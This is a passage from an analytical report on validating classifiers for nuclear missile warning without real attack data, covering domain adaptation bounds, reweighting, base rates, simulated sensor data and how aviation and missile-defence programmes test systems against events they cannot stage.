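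The joint error is even harder to estimate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable" and says that quantifying it usually requires some labelled target data. It could well be large for a classifier that uses only infrared tracks, because any rule based on the plume will misclassify either a test launch or an attack that looks identical to it.

The popular assumption of covariate shift is not enough to replace the missing terms. Under covariate shift, the correct label for a given input is the same in both domains, and only the mix of inputs changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, even then, no algorithm without labelled target examples can guarantee success unless the domains are also similar and some rule works well on both.

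An example in the survey, adapted here to launches, shows why similarity alone is insufficient. Suppose peak brightness runs from 1 to 200, all test launches have odd values, all attacks have even values, and the model can only choose a brightness threshold. Any range of brightness contains almost equal shares of the tests and the attacks, so the distance between tests and attacks is tiny. The rule "never report an attack" is still perfect on the tests and misses every attack. The distance depends on what the model can distinguish, so it would be large for a more flexible model that could separate odd from even values.

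A more realistic danger is that several rules fit the archive equally well. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an abstract example that can easily be adapted to missile warning. Suppose the archive contains only conventional attacks, which involve many missiles with short burns, and tests, which involve single missiles with long burns. The rules "many missiles means attack" and "short burn means attack" both classify the archive perfectly. A nuclear attack with many long-burning missiles would trigger the first rule but not the second, and nothing in the archive shows which rule is better. An engineer would choose to count missiles, but only by drawing on knowledge of how nuclear wars might start.

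None of this proves that a classifier would miss an attack. The bound is an upper limit, and the actual error might be small.

### Reweighting the archive

When a dataset has the wrong proportions, statisticians often correct it by reweighting. They weight each type of event by its expected frequency in operation divided by its frequency in the dataset. Suppose 90 per cent of the archive's launches were under clear skies and 10 per cent under cloud, but the expected shares in operation are 60 and 40 per cent. The clear launches get a weight of 0.67 and the cloudy ones a weight of 4. If the classifier's error rate is 1 per cent in clear weather and 6 per cent under cloud, its average error is 1.5 per cent in the archive and 3 per cent after reweighting, which is the right figure for operation.

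This works because the archive has cloudy launches to reweight. As examples become rarer, the estimate becomes less stable. If only one event in an archive of 10,000 is a large salvo, but large salvoes make up half the target population, that event gets a weight of 5,000. Half the estimate then depends on whether the classifier got that one event right.

With no examples, the weight would be a half divided by zero. Johansson and colleagues state formally that the source must have at least some minimum density everywhere the target can occur. Otherwise, reweighting does not apply without modification.

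Software may not flag the problem, because it calculates weights only for events in the archive. Suppose the classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on benign events, and attacks make up half the target. Every benign event gets a weight of 0.5, there are no attacks to weight, and the program reports an error of 0.05 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 per cent to just over 50 per cent. An assessor who sees a reweighted error rate should ask how many real events were used to represent each part of the target.

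Reweighting can make results worse even where the source does have examples. Ben David, Lu and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, but reweighting greatly improves the result for one and ruins it for the other. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) mentions that a bound can also be obtained by assuming that the error is small in the part of the target that the source does not cover. For a warning classifier, that would mean assuming the low miss rate that the bound is supposed to show.

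### Base rates

Suppose builders train a model on half simulated attacks and half benign events. In operation, it outputs a 99 per cent probability of attack. If its probabilities are accurate for the training mix, this score means that such sensor data are 99 times as likely in an attack as in a benign event.

The training mix had one benign event for each attack event. Suppose instead that one event in a million is part of an attack, so there are 999,999 benign events for each attack event. With the same sensor data, the odds of an attack are then 99 to 999,999, a probability of about 0.01 per cent. Only the base rate, the share of events that are part of an attack, has changed.

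| Share of events that are attacks | Probability of attack when the model reports 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

At a base rate of one attack per million events, the model would have to report a probability of 99.9999 per cent to imply an even chance of attack, and its builders would have to show that it was accurate to that many digits. The 10,000 benign events without a false alarm are far too few to show this, because the true rate could still be as high as 300 false alarms per million events, against one real attack. Even if the classifier never missed an attack, the builders could guarantee only that at least about one alarm in 300 was real.

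If independent radar data also favoured an attack by 99 to 1, the combined ratio would be 9,801 to 1, and the probability of an attack would rise from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The correction assumes that the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls label shift. Builders can check whether benign events still look the same by comparing the training data with recent records. They cannot do this for attacks because there are no real records, so the ratio of 99 to 1 combines measured data on benign events with simulated data on attacks.

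The one-in-a-million figure is also invented, and a realistic one would vary with events. During a war between nuclear powers, the officers responsible for attack assessment might reasonably use a much higher base rate than on a quiet day. They could choose the base rate themselves if the classifier reported the ratio instead of a probability. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for alerts with a confidence score, and anyone who reads such a score needs to know what base rate the builders assumed.

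### An attacker who chooses

The argument so far assumes that attacks come from a fixed distribution that nobody has been able to sample. A deeper objection is that no such distribution exists. An attacker, unlike a cloud, can study the warning system and look for whatever it handles worst. Even 299 recorded attacks, all detected, would therefore be poor evidence that the system would detect the next one, because the next attacker could learn from them too.

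Averages are particularly misleading in this situation. Suppose a classifier misses 1 per cent of large salvoes, 2 per cent of small ones and 30 per cent of attacks that begin with damage to the sensors. If the builders assume that these make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of attacks, the average miss rate is 1.4 per cent. But an attacker who knows the weakness will damage the sensors first, so the relevant miss rate is 30 per cent.

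The objection also applies to false alarms, because the limit of 3 in 10,000 covers only the kinds of accidents already in the archive, not events that an enemy stages.

An attacker's choices have limits. A missile must reach a certain speed to cover a given distance, and a rocket motor powerful enough to do that gives off a lot of heat. States can also count many of each other's silos, submarines and test flights. Some ways of fooling a classifier, such as firing very few missiles, would also weaken the attack. Builders could therefore list the attacks that are physically possible with known arsenals and require the classifier to perform well on each, without assuming how often each would occur.

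Zhao formalizes this approach as controlling the highest error over a set of possible environments. Someone has to specify a plausible set. If it is too large, the task is impossible because the set will include environments in which the labels are arbitrary, and if it is too small, it may omit the change that matters.

The reply works best for detecting launches, where physics constrains the signal. It is weaker for attack assessment, because physics does not determine how many missiles an attacker fires first, what else happens that day or how the attacker disguises the attack. Knowledge of arsenals is also incomplete, especially for new missiles and orbital weapons. Listing possible attacks also aims for completeness rather than representativeness, so a dataset built this way would not satisfy EASA's definition of representative data. Since nobody has recorded any of the attacks on the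 list, the builders would have to simulate every one.

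## Making synthetic sensor data and testing whether it carries over

A simulator can generate as many attacks as its builders want, all correctly labeled because the builders chose what to simulate. It is hard to find out whether a classifier trained on simulations also works on real recordings. Engineers call the drop in performance from simulated to real data the sim-to-real gap. In published experiments the gap ranges from slight to almost total, and researchers have measured it only where they had real examples of the target.

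### From a missile model to a sensor reading

A simulator of launch data is a chain of models, each of which feeds the next:

- The missile model gives the missile's position, speed and orientation at each moment, and the times at which each stage burns.
- For an infrared sensor, a plume model calculates how much radiation the exhaust gives off in each direction. For a radar, a reflection model calculates how much of each pulse returns to the antenna.
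- The atmosphere and background model subtracts the radiation that air absorbs and adds everything else in view, such as sunlit cloud, land and sea.
- The sensor model turns the result into readings, with the blur, noise and limited brightness range of the real instrument.

An attack simulation also needs a scenario, which sets how many missiles are launched, from where, and when. Engineers can check the four models against recorded test launches, but not the scenario.

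*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes two simulators that produce radar images of military vehicles for the French defence ministry. Both start from a 3D model of a vehicle and assign a material to each surface. They calculate how radar waves bounce between the surfaces and the ground, then add up the reflections to form an ideal, noise-free image. A sensor function blurs this image to the resolution of the real radar and adds noise. Simulating ten vehicles from three elevations and at every half degree around the compass produces 21,600 images. The faster simulator, Salsa, can now produce that many in under ten minutes on one graphics card, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

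Errors can enter at any stage of the simulation. SPEED+, a public set of spacecraft images, comes from a renderer that shades metal and foil with a formula chosen for speed. According to *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026), the scene model is wrong because this formula misses bright glints and hard shadows. The sensor model is also wrong because it leaves out what happens inside a real camera when too much light reaches the detector.

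### Altered recordings, physics simulations and generative models

Altering real recordings is the most conservative way to make synthetic data. Builders can shift, rotate or dim a recorded event, or insert a simulated object into a real background. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) takes the second approach to methane leaks. Its real data contain only 100 reference plumes, 79 of them from five basins, so the researchers add simulated plumes to real satellite methane maps, keeping the real background and sensor noise. Builders of a warning dataset could likewise insert simulated launches into recorded infrared scenes. This would not show how the sensor and its software respond to hundreds of launches at once, because no recording contains that.

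Physics simulation can produce data for events that nobody has recorded, such as large salvoes and launches from new regions, but it can only reproduce effects that its developers included. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) contrasts such mathematical models, which start from the laws of thermal radiation, with newer deep-learning methods.

Those newer methods include generative models, which learn from examples to produce new data that resemble them. They are good at texture and noise, which physics simulators often get wrong. But they need real examples and do badly on cases those examples don't cover. Camus and colleagues note that generative networks have made simulated radar images look more like measured ones, with classification accuracy of almost 95 per cent, but could not refine vehicle classes missing from their training data.

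Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024) ran into a related problem in *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* when they used a generative model to make satellite images of a nuclear power plant in autumn and winter. When they weighted the text prompt heavily, the model produced backgrounds seen from near the ground, because satellite views were scarce in its training data. They also warn that synthetic images tend to reproduce their makers' preconceptions of what a plant looks like. A generative model trained on a warning archive would presumably produce more of the test launches and Middle Eastern salvoes already in the archive.

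Hybrid methods, which combine simulation with machine learning, face the same difficulty. In *Training robust anomaly detection using ML-Enhanced simulations*, Feldman (2020) used one neural network to make the output of a crude satellite simulator more realistic and another to add lifelike noise. The demonstration used artificial waves because Feldman could not access the high-fidelity simulators at the time. It did not show whether the enhanced output is valid for situations that no real data cover.

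### Radar images of vehicles

SAMPLE, a public dataset from 2019, pairs measured radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated ones. In 2021 Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers on the simulated images that correctly identified almost 95 per cent of the measured ones. That figure overstates how well the method works, because SAMPLE's makers had used detailed knowledge of the measured vehicles to match the simulations to them, and the images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle. According to Camus and colleagues, accuracy fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable set-up.

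Their own 2025 experiment is closer to what a military user would face. They downloaded one 3D model per vehicle from the internet and did not tune it to the vehicles in the test. They tested on 3,203 measured images from MSTAR, an older public set that covers all 360 degrees around each vehicle. Classifiers trained on the output of one simulator, MOCEM, got 80.58 per cent right, and those trained on Salsa's output got 86.35 per cent. The two simulators used the same 3D models and the same basic approximations of how radar waves behave, so fairly small differences in the modelling changed accuracy by almost six percentage points. Training on both together gave 87.91 per cent.

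The classifiers identified 99 per cent of the images of the D7, a bulldozer, but mistook 20.4 per cent of those of the T-72 tank for the similar T-62. A classifier of missile types could likewise confuse two missiles of similar size. The team also reports similar results on a second set of measurements, taken of different targets with a different radar. The people making the synthetic data had never seen these measurements, which is reassuring because researchers who know the test images can unintentionally tune a simulator to them.

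### Photographs of a model spacecraft

The task in SPEED+ is different: estimating a satellite's position and orientation from one image. The dataset contains about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a physical model of it, but no photographs of the satellite in orbit. The "lightbox" photographs use soft light like that reflected from Earth, and the "sunlamp" photographs use a harsh beam like direct sunlight.

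In an earlier competition, held in 2019 on the predecessor of SPEED+, the ten best entries scored between 2.7 and 40 times worse on photographs than on synthetic images, according to Dolgov. The organisers ranked the entries on synthetic images, and the winner had only the third-best score on photographs.

Three newer studies trained models on the synthetic images and tested them on the photographs. Dolgov used a deliberately simple model. *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (Singh, Chenni and colleagues, 2025) used a small network as a baseline. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) started from DINOv3, a large vision model that Meta had trained on ordinary images. The table gives the average error in orientation, which would be about 126 degrees for random guessing.

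| Model, with no photographs of Tango in training | Lightbox error | Sunlamp error |
|---|---|---|
| Dolgov, simple model | 66.8° | 87.9° |
| Singh and colleagues, baseline | 65.9° | 76.1° |
| Church and Nikolian, DINOv3 with its weights frozen | 15.5° | 24.5° |
| Church and Nikolian, small baseline | 3.6° | 5.2° |
| Church and Nikolian, DINOv3 adapted to the task | 1.9° | 2.3° |
| Church and Nikolian, three larger adapted models combined | 1.2° | 1.6° |

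The synthetic images came from the same set in every row, so the gap depends on the model as well as the simulator. Part of the difference arises because Dolgov's model was already wrong by 18 degrees on synthetic images. The studies also prepared the images differently, and Church and Nikolian cropped them using the known position of the satellite. Still, the results refute any general claim that synthetic training cannot work. They also suggest that developers could train a large model on the real sensor data in the benign half of a warning archive before training it on simulated attacks.

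A low average error does not rule out rare, large errors. The best combination in the table was still wrong by more than 30 degrees on about 0.2 per cent of the sunlamp photographs, or roughly six out of 2,791.

### Runways at night

Runway detection is the closest match to the problem of a missing class. The first version of *LARD* (2023), a public dataset for aircraft landing systems, consisted mostly of synthetic images. Later work at Airbus and French research institutes had a private set of photographs taken from aircraft by day and by night, which LARD lacked.

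In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained runway detectors without any real night photographs. They used 1,000 real day photographs from 19 airports, 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, or both. Half of the simulator images showed night. They then tested the detectors on 200 day and 200 night photographs from eight other airports. The scores below, out of 100, combine how many runways a detector finds, how precisely it locates them and how many false detections it makes.

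| Training images | Real day photographs | Real night photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real day only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Both, with features aligned | 67.50 | 43.75 |

Synthetic night images nearly tripled the score at night, a condition absent from the real training data. This is good evidence that simulation can partly make up for missing real data. But the night scores remained well below the day scores, and the team needed the 200 night photographs to know whether the true figure was 43 or 15. Night is also only a mild change from day, because a runway keeps its shape after dark.

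### Drones in infrared

There seems to be no public experiment of this kind on missile launches. The nearest infrared case is *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), in which Liiv, Soodla and colleagues made 20,000 synthetic images by creating infrared-like backgrounds with an image generator, placing 3D drone models in them and adding noise. They tested several detectors on 3,000 real thermal images.

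For every detector but one, training on the 20,000 synthetic images gave no better results than training on 100 real ones. The exception, an older design called Faster R-CNN, scored almost nothing after training on the 100 real images, so almost any score would have been higher. Every detector did better when trained on the synthetic images and then the 100 real ones than when trained on the real ones alone, and the best scored 0.713 out of 1. Adding images of birds raised this to 0.723, but the team did not repeat the runs, so the difference could be chance.

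The synthetic images differed from the real ones in two ways. Real drones heat unevenly, and a measure of sharp changes in brightness varied over four times as much on real drones as on synthetic ones. Real thermal cameras also stretch the contrast of each scene automatically, which the synthetic pipeline did not copy. The real datasets also differed from each other because they used different cameras.

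This experiment is weak evidence against simulated launch data, because its images imitated the look of infrared without a physical model of heat, and because a rocket plume is far brighter than a small drone. But it does show that a realistic target shape is not enough when the simulated sensor is wrong.

### Randomising the simulator's settings

Nobody can set every parameter of a simulator correctly, so builders often vary the parameters widely, hoping that real data will look like one more variation. This technique is called domain randomisation.

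Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, measured how one simulation setting, the roughness of the ground, affected classifier accuracy. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it, which changes the image. Classifiers trained without this effect got 77.93 per cent of the measured images right. Simulating perfectly flat ground raised the figure to 79.43 per cent, and nine kinds of rough ground raised it to between 82.34 and 86.42 per cent. Choosing one of the nine at random for each training image gave 86.5 per cent.

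Randomising therefore did no better than the best single guess, but the team did not need to know which guess was best. Randomising scored about four points higher than the worst rough-ground setting. Leaving the effect out of the simulator lowered the score by twice as much, and varying the other settings did not make up for the loss.

Randomisation also helps only if the variations resemble the conditions the model will face. Dolgov varied brightness and contrast and added blur, noise and artificial glare to prepare the model for harsh sunlight. In the version that retrained part of the underlying network, the error fell by about 10 degrees in soft light, in all three training runs. In harsh light it rose in one run and fell in the other two, so the average improvement of 4 degrees could be noise. The variations resembled soft light more than the harsh light they were meant for, and Dolgov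 needed photographs to discover this. If developers randomised simulated attacks and misjudged how an attack differs from a test, they would have no real attack data to help them discover the mistake.

### Mixing in a few real examples

A small number of real examples can reduce error more than tuning does. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the sunlamp error was 76.05 degrees after training on synthetic images alone and 27.41 degrees after training on 250 labelled photographs alone. Training on the synthetic images and then the photographs reduced it to 20.97 degrees. Training on both together, with a method that penalised differences in how the model processed them, reduced it to 11.58 degrees with 250 photographs and 7.84 with 500.

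Church and Nikolian later did much better with no photographs in training, so real examples are not always necessary. They did use the photographs to compare settings, so to check that this had not inflated their results, they chose the final settings on the even-numbered photographs and tested on the odd-numbered ones. The errors were 1.22 degrees for lightbox and 1.52 degrees for sunlamp, about the same as before.

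For a warning classifier, recorded test launches could serve this purpose in detection and in identifying missile types, but not in attack assessment. Developers could also use them to correct a simulator's sensor noise.

### Adapting to real backgrounds

Some techniques need real data but no labels. One uses real images instead of synthetic ones to recalculate the averages that put a network's internal signals on a common scale. In Dolgov's test this cut the error by about 5 degrees on lightbox photographs and 9 on sunlamp ones. In another, called self-training, a model labels real images and then learns from those labels. This reduced one group's errors on SPEED+ from 3.27 to 2.57 degrees for lightbox and from 4.06 to 3.25 for sunlamp, according to figures that Church and Nikolian collected.

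A third technique, shown in the "features aligned" row of the runway table, trains the network to represent real and synthetic objects in similar ways. It scored 0.73 points higher than simple mixing by day and 0.37 points higher by night, so on this evidence it is hardly worth the extra effort.

Alignment could seriously harm an attack classifier. Suppose half the simulated events are attacks and all the recorded events are benign. A method that makes the simulated events as a whole look like the recorded ones can succeed only by making simulated attacks look benign, which erases the difference the classifier is supposed to learn. Chigot and colleagues avoided this problem because they compared runways with runways. The builders of a warning classifier would have to align simulated benign events with recorded benign events and leave attacks out of the alignment. They would then have to assume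 that a correction learned on benign events also suits attacks. Nobody can check that assumption, just as nobody can fill in the missing distance term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

### One simulator for both training and testing

Without data from real attacks, builders will be tempted to split simulated attacks into a training set and a test set. Both sets will then contain any mistakes the simulator makes. If it gives every plume the wrong shape, a classifier that learned that shape will still do well on the test, because the score measures agreement with the simulator.

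In the 2026 radar study, Camus and colleagues made a simulated counterpart of each of the 3,203 measured test images, with the same vehicle type and viewing angle but newly generated ground. They also distorted the simulated images to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. Classifiers trained on varied ground averaged 93.59 per cent accuracy on the simulated images and about 87 per cent on the measured ones. Their error rate on measured images was therefore about 13 per cent, about twice the 6.4 per cent found in the simulated test.

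Confidence scores degrade even more. Dolgov used 1,000 synthetic images that the model had not seen to set a margin of error that contained the right orientation about 90 per cent of the time. The margin still worked on other synthetic images, but on photographs it contained the right orientation only 21 to 38 per cent of the time in soft light and 9 to 15 per cent in harsh light. For one version of the model, getting back to 90 per cent would have required widening the margin from about 30 degrees to 160, which covers 78 per cent of all possible orientations. A user would have had no sign of the problem, because the model gave the same margin for wrong answers as for right ones. A warning classifier that relied on simulated attacks could be wrong in the same way when it reported a 99 per cent probability of attack.

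Testing a model on a second simulator is better than testing it only on the one that produced its training data. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered the same landing approaches with five programs, producing about 110,000 images. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane and poorly on the other four. The detector trained on all five had the best average. An assessor could reasonably ask for this kind of cross-test, since a classifier that fails on a second simulator has probably learned some quirk of the first.

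Passing the cross-test proves less, because simulators can share mistakes. Detectors trained on Bing Maps images worked well on ArcGIS images, and vice versa, probably because both programs drape flat satellite pictures over the ground. Two attack simulators might likewise share a plume model or, more seriously, assumptions about how a nuclear war would begin.

A poor cross-test result does not reliably predict poor performance on real photographs either. X-Plane did worst of the five in *LARD 2.0*, where all the reported tests used synthetic images. But when Chigot and colleagues trained a detector on X-Plane day images alone, it scored 59.04 on real day photographs, slightly more than the 58.60 from training on real photographs. The results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different detectors and Chigot's team had ten times as many synthetic images as real ones.

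### When all the attacks are simulated and all the benign events are real

A classifier trained on simulated attacks may also learn to tell simulations from recordings instead of attacks from benign events, a weakness that the vehicle, spacecraft and runway datasets do not share. Suppose the builders combine 10,000 recorded benign events with 10,000 simulated attacks. Any trace of the simulator, such as noise that is slightly too smooth, then predicts the label perfectly. A classifier that relied on such a trace would score 100 per cent on a test set made the same way, but it would classify a real attack as benign because the data would come from a real sensor.

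Such traces are easy to find. In the drone images of Liiv and colleagues, the biggest measured difference between real and synthetic images was in how unevenly pixels were spread over the brightness levels, with averages 1.24 standard deviations apart. If this measure is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a single cut-off would correctly sort about 73 per cent of the images into real and synthetic. A neural network could combine many such clues.

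The remedy is to also simulate benign events with the same software and settings and include them in training. The assessor should then compare the classifier's results on simulated and recorded test launches. If the classifier labels many simulated launches as attacks but few recorded ones, it has learned to recognize simulated data. Inserting the simulated attacks into real backgrounds also helps, provided the builders insert simulated benign launches in the same way.

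### Measuring the gap on events that did happen

Researchers could measure all the gaps described here because they had real images of the target, from 200 night photographs to several thousand radar images. Camus and colleagues suggest that real measurements are more useful for adjusting a simulator and validating a classifier than for training. Builders of an attack classifier have no real attack data for either purpose, but they can test how well their simulator would have substituted for real data on other events.

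They could copy the design of the runway experiment. They would choose a missile type with many recorded launches, replace all those recordings in the training data with simulations, train the classifier, and test it on the recordings they had removed. Repeating this for each well-recorded type would show how much the gap varies. If the classifier lost between 2 and 9 points on eleven types and 40 on the twelfth, the assessor would know that the simulator usually works but sometimes fails badly, and could ask what was different about the twelfth. The builders could do the same with salvoes by removing the largest ones and simulating them from what they knew about smaller ones.

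Whoever makes the simulations should not see the removed recordings, as in the French team's blind test. This will be difficult for events whose details are widely known, such as the April 2024 attack on Israel. The removed events would also resemble the rest of the archive more closely than a nuclear attack would, so the measured gaps would probably be too small.

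## How other fields validate simulations of events they cannot stage

Engineers in several other fields have to approve systems for events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. They test on simulations and tie these to whatever they can measure. Aircraft collision avoidance, missile defence, driverless cars and seismic monitoring all work this way to some extent, with very different amounts of real data. To compare them with nuclear warning, an assessor can ask three questions about each:

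- Did anyone check the parts of the simulation against measurements?
- Did anyone check the whole against a real case of the event?
- Does an adversary shape the event?

Checking the parts is not enough, because accurate parts can still combine into an inaccurate whole, for instance when 200 plumes appear at once.

### Collisions between aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems imminent. ACAS X is its designated successor. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that passenger jets currently collide in mid-air about once per 650 million flight hours. Developers can't wait for collisions or stage them, so they test these systems on millions of simulated encounters.

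The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how two aircraft move in the last minute or so before they pass each other. With unlimited radar data, developers could simply replay recorded encounters. But near-collisions are so rare that developers have to generalise from limited records, as Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*. The first American model, from 1984, used data from 12 radar sites and simulated only vertical movement. In *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008), the same team, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes how it built a much more detailed one for aircraft in contact with air traffic control:

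1. The team collected nine months of tracks from more than 120 radars, covering about 24 million flight hours.
2. Software picked out 5.2 million possible encounters. The team discarded poor tracks, pairs that needed a different model, and aircraft that were close on purpose, such as those in formation. This left 411,867 encounters.
3. The team described each encounter with 16 variables, such as altitude, airspeed, turn rate and the distance at which the aircraft passed. It divided each variable into bands and counted the encounters in each.
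4. A search program compared different networks of dependencies between the variables, and the team kept the one that scored best against the data.
5. To generate an encounter, a program draws a value for each variable in turn. A second network then changes the aircraft's climb and turn rates second by second.

The 16 variables have about 453 billion possible combinations of bands, and the recorded encounters could cover fewer than one in a million of them. The network can work without data on the rest because each variable depends directly on at most five others, so the team needed only enough data to estimate those smaller relationships. For example, 48 per cent of the encounters were in the lowest altitude layer, and 11 per cent of those were in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports. The program draws the altitude first and then the type of airspace, using the proportions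 recorded at that altitude.

Builders of a warning dataset could model benign launches in the same way, but they could not extend the model to attacks because they have no attack data. The team adds one to every count so that no combination has zero probability. This hardly changes a row with thousands of encounters, but it makes every option in an empty row equally likely. A launch model with six bands of salvo size and no recorded attacks would give each band a one-in-six chance, so an attack with a single missile would be as likely as one with more than 500.

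### Sampling the encounters that matter

Most encounters drawn from the model are harmless. The usual measure of failure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues note that if such an event had a probability of one in a billion, developers would have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability reliably.

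Importance sampling reduces the work. The developers deliberately draw dangerous encounters too often and then correct for this by reweighting the results. Kochenderfer and colleagues replace the miss distances from the model with much smaller ones, so that about 17 per cent of the simulated encounters would be near-collisions if nobody took avoiding action. They then estimate the true probability as:

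P ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *cᵢ pᵢ*/*qᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of simulated encounters, and *cᵢ* is 1 if encounter *i* ends in a near-collision and 0 otherwise. The miss distances in encounter *i* have probability density *pᵢ* under the encounter model and *qᵢ* under the altered sampling.

Builders of a warning classifier could just as easily simulate difficult attacks more often. But because there are no recorded attacks, they would have no values for *pᵢ* and could not combine the results into one miss rate.

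Developers also search for failures. Katz and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learning program looks for the most likely sequence of events that makes a system fail. Builders of a warning classifier could not say which failure was most likely, but they could look for the smallest change to a simulated attack that makes the classifier miss it after recognising the original correctly.

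### What real flights added

The encounter model's builders checked it against the radar data on features that were not variables in the model. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46 per cent of the recorded encounters and 11.42 per cent of 10,000 generated ones. Encounters in which the aircraft were already close 40 seconds beforehand made up 0.34 per cent of the recorded ones and 0.56 per cent of the generated ones. The builders concluded that the model was realistic. That seems fair for altitude crossings, but the model produced nearly two-thirds too many of the rarer type, a difference too large to be due to chance. This error at least makes the test harder for TCAS, which does less well in such encounters. The check was also not independent, because it reused the data from which the team had built the model.

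Developers then tested the real system in flight. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, they staged 279 scripted encounters at safe distances and used the results to correct the simulation. Pilots also flew with the system in normal operations across the United States for nine months. Katz and colleagues report that the scripted flights exposed several performance problems, and that the nine-month trial led to changes in the alerts and the tracking software. Simulation alone was evidently not enough, even though it was based on hundreds of thousands of recorded encounters.

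TCAS has also been in wide use since the 1990s. It broadcasts a report every time it advises a pilot to climb or descend, and researchers and regulators collect these reports to look for faults. The estimate of its benefit still comes from simulation, in which it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews obey. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

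Another limit is that developers can exclude difficult cases that later occur. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington below 1,000 feet. Kochenderfer and colleagues had left encounters at that height out of their model, partly because TCAS would give no instructions there. According to the NTSB (2026), the American accident investigator, the airliner's crew received a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb or descend, because TCAS does not give such instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed. In February 2026 it recommended studying whether ACAS Xa could give warnings at lower altitudes. It also asked for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters.

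In collision avoidance, therefore, the parts are well checked, pilots have tested the whole system at safe distances, and there is no adversary. The radar data probably included no collisions involving passenger jets, since 24 million flight hours would contain about 0.04 of them at the current rate. But the radars had recorded near misses, which become collisions when the distance between the aircraft shrinks to zero. No change in a single measurement turns a test launch into a nuclear attack, so collision avoidance does not prove that simulation can replace examples of the event itself.

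### Missile attacks on the United States and its allies

American missile defence has to work against attacks that have never happened, so the Missile Defense Agency relies heavily on simulation. Engineers verify that each model's software does what its designers intended and validate it against real measurements. The model then needs accreditation, a formal decision that it is good enough for a stated use. As with a dataset, approval for one use does not carry over to another.

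The most recent public assessment, *Missile Defense System*, covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. In it, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that independent accreditation had sped up but that "significant gaps remain". Patriot, the army's main short-range missile defence system, had no accredited model, and nobody had validated the models of the debris that an interception leaves behind. DOT&E gives neither the number of accredited models nor the total, so outsiders cannot work out what share is still unaccredited. It planned to give more detail in a classified report in February 2026.

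Flight tests supply the measurements for checking the parts. Defense Daily reported an early example in which the agency recreated a completed flight test in its simulation to help validate the models. DOT&E wants more realistic flight tests, because the agency often designs them to demonstrate one new capability. A test may also simulate the interception instead of carrying it out. In June 2025 a new long-range radar tracked a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile, but the homeland defence system only simulated shooting it down.

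Nobody has checked the whole homeland system against a large attack, even in a complete simulation. The agency was developing a detailed digital simulation of the whole system but removed its funding in fiscal year 2024 and had not restored it a year later. DOT&E judges that the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed without such a tool". It does say the system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, but it limits the claim to those conditions because the tests were similarly limited.

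Wars have provided some of the missing checks for regional defence. Ships and land-based interceptors engaged Iranian missiles fired at Israel in 2024 and 2025, and Patriot showed some ability against the salvo fired at Al Udeid in Qatar. DOT&E calls the agency's analysis of such events highly valuable for improving software and planning tests. But DOT&E had no access to the army's data on how Patriot performed in Ukraine, and an outside assessor of a classified warning archive could face the same obstacle.

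Every year since 2021, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has found that other countries develop missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops targets and threat models to represent them. As one remedy, it suggests a parametric target, whose characteristics testers can change quickly to cover a range of possible missiles. Builders of simulated attacks could likewise vary each weapon's characteristics instead of relying on a single intelligence estimate.

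The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a similar weakness in the testing of the Next Generation Interceptor, a newer project intended for more complex attacks on the United States. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) reported that the Missile Defense Agency was testing the interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how it would be used. One of GAO's five recommendations was to correct this. The Defense Department agreed with only one of the five, and GAO cannot force it to adopt the others.

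### Crashes and rare scenes on the road

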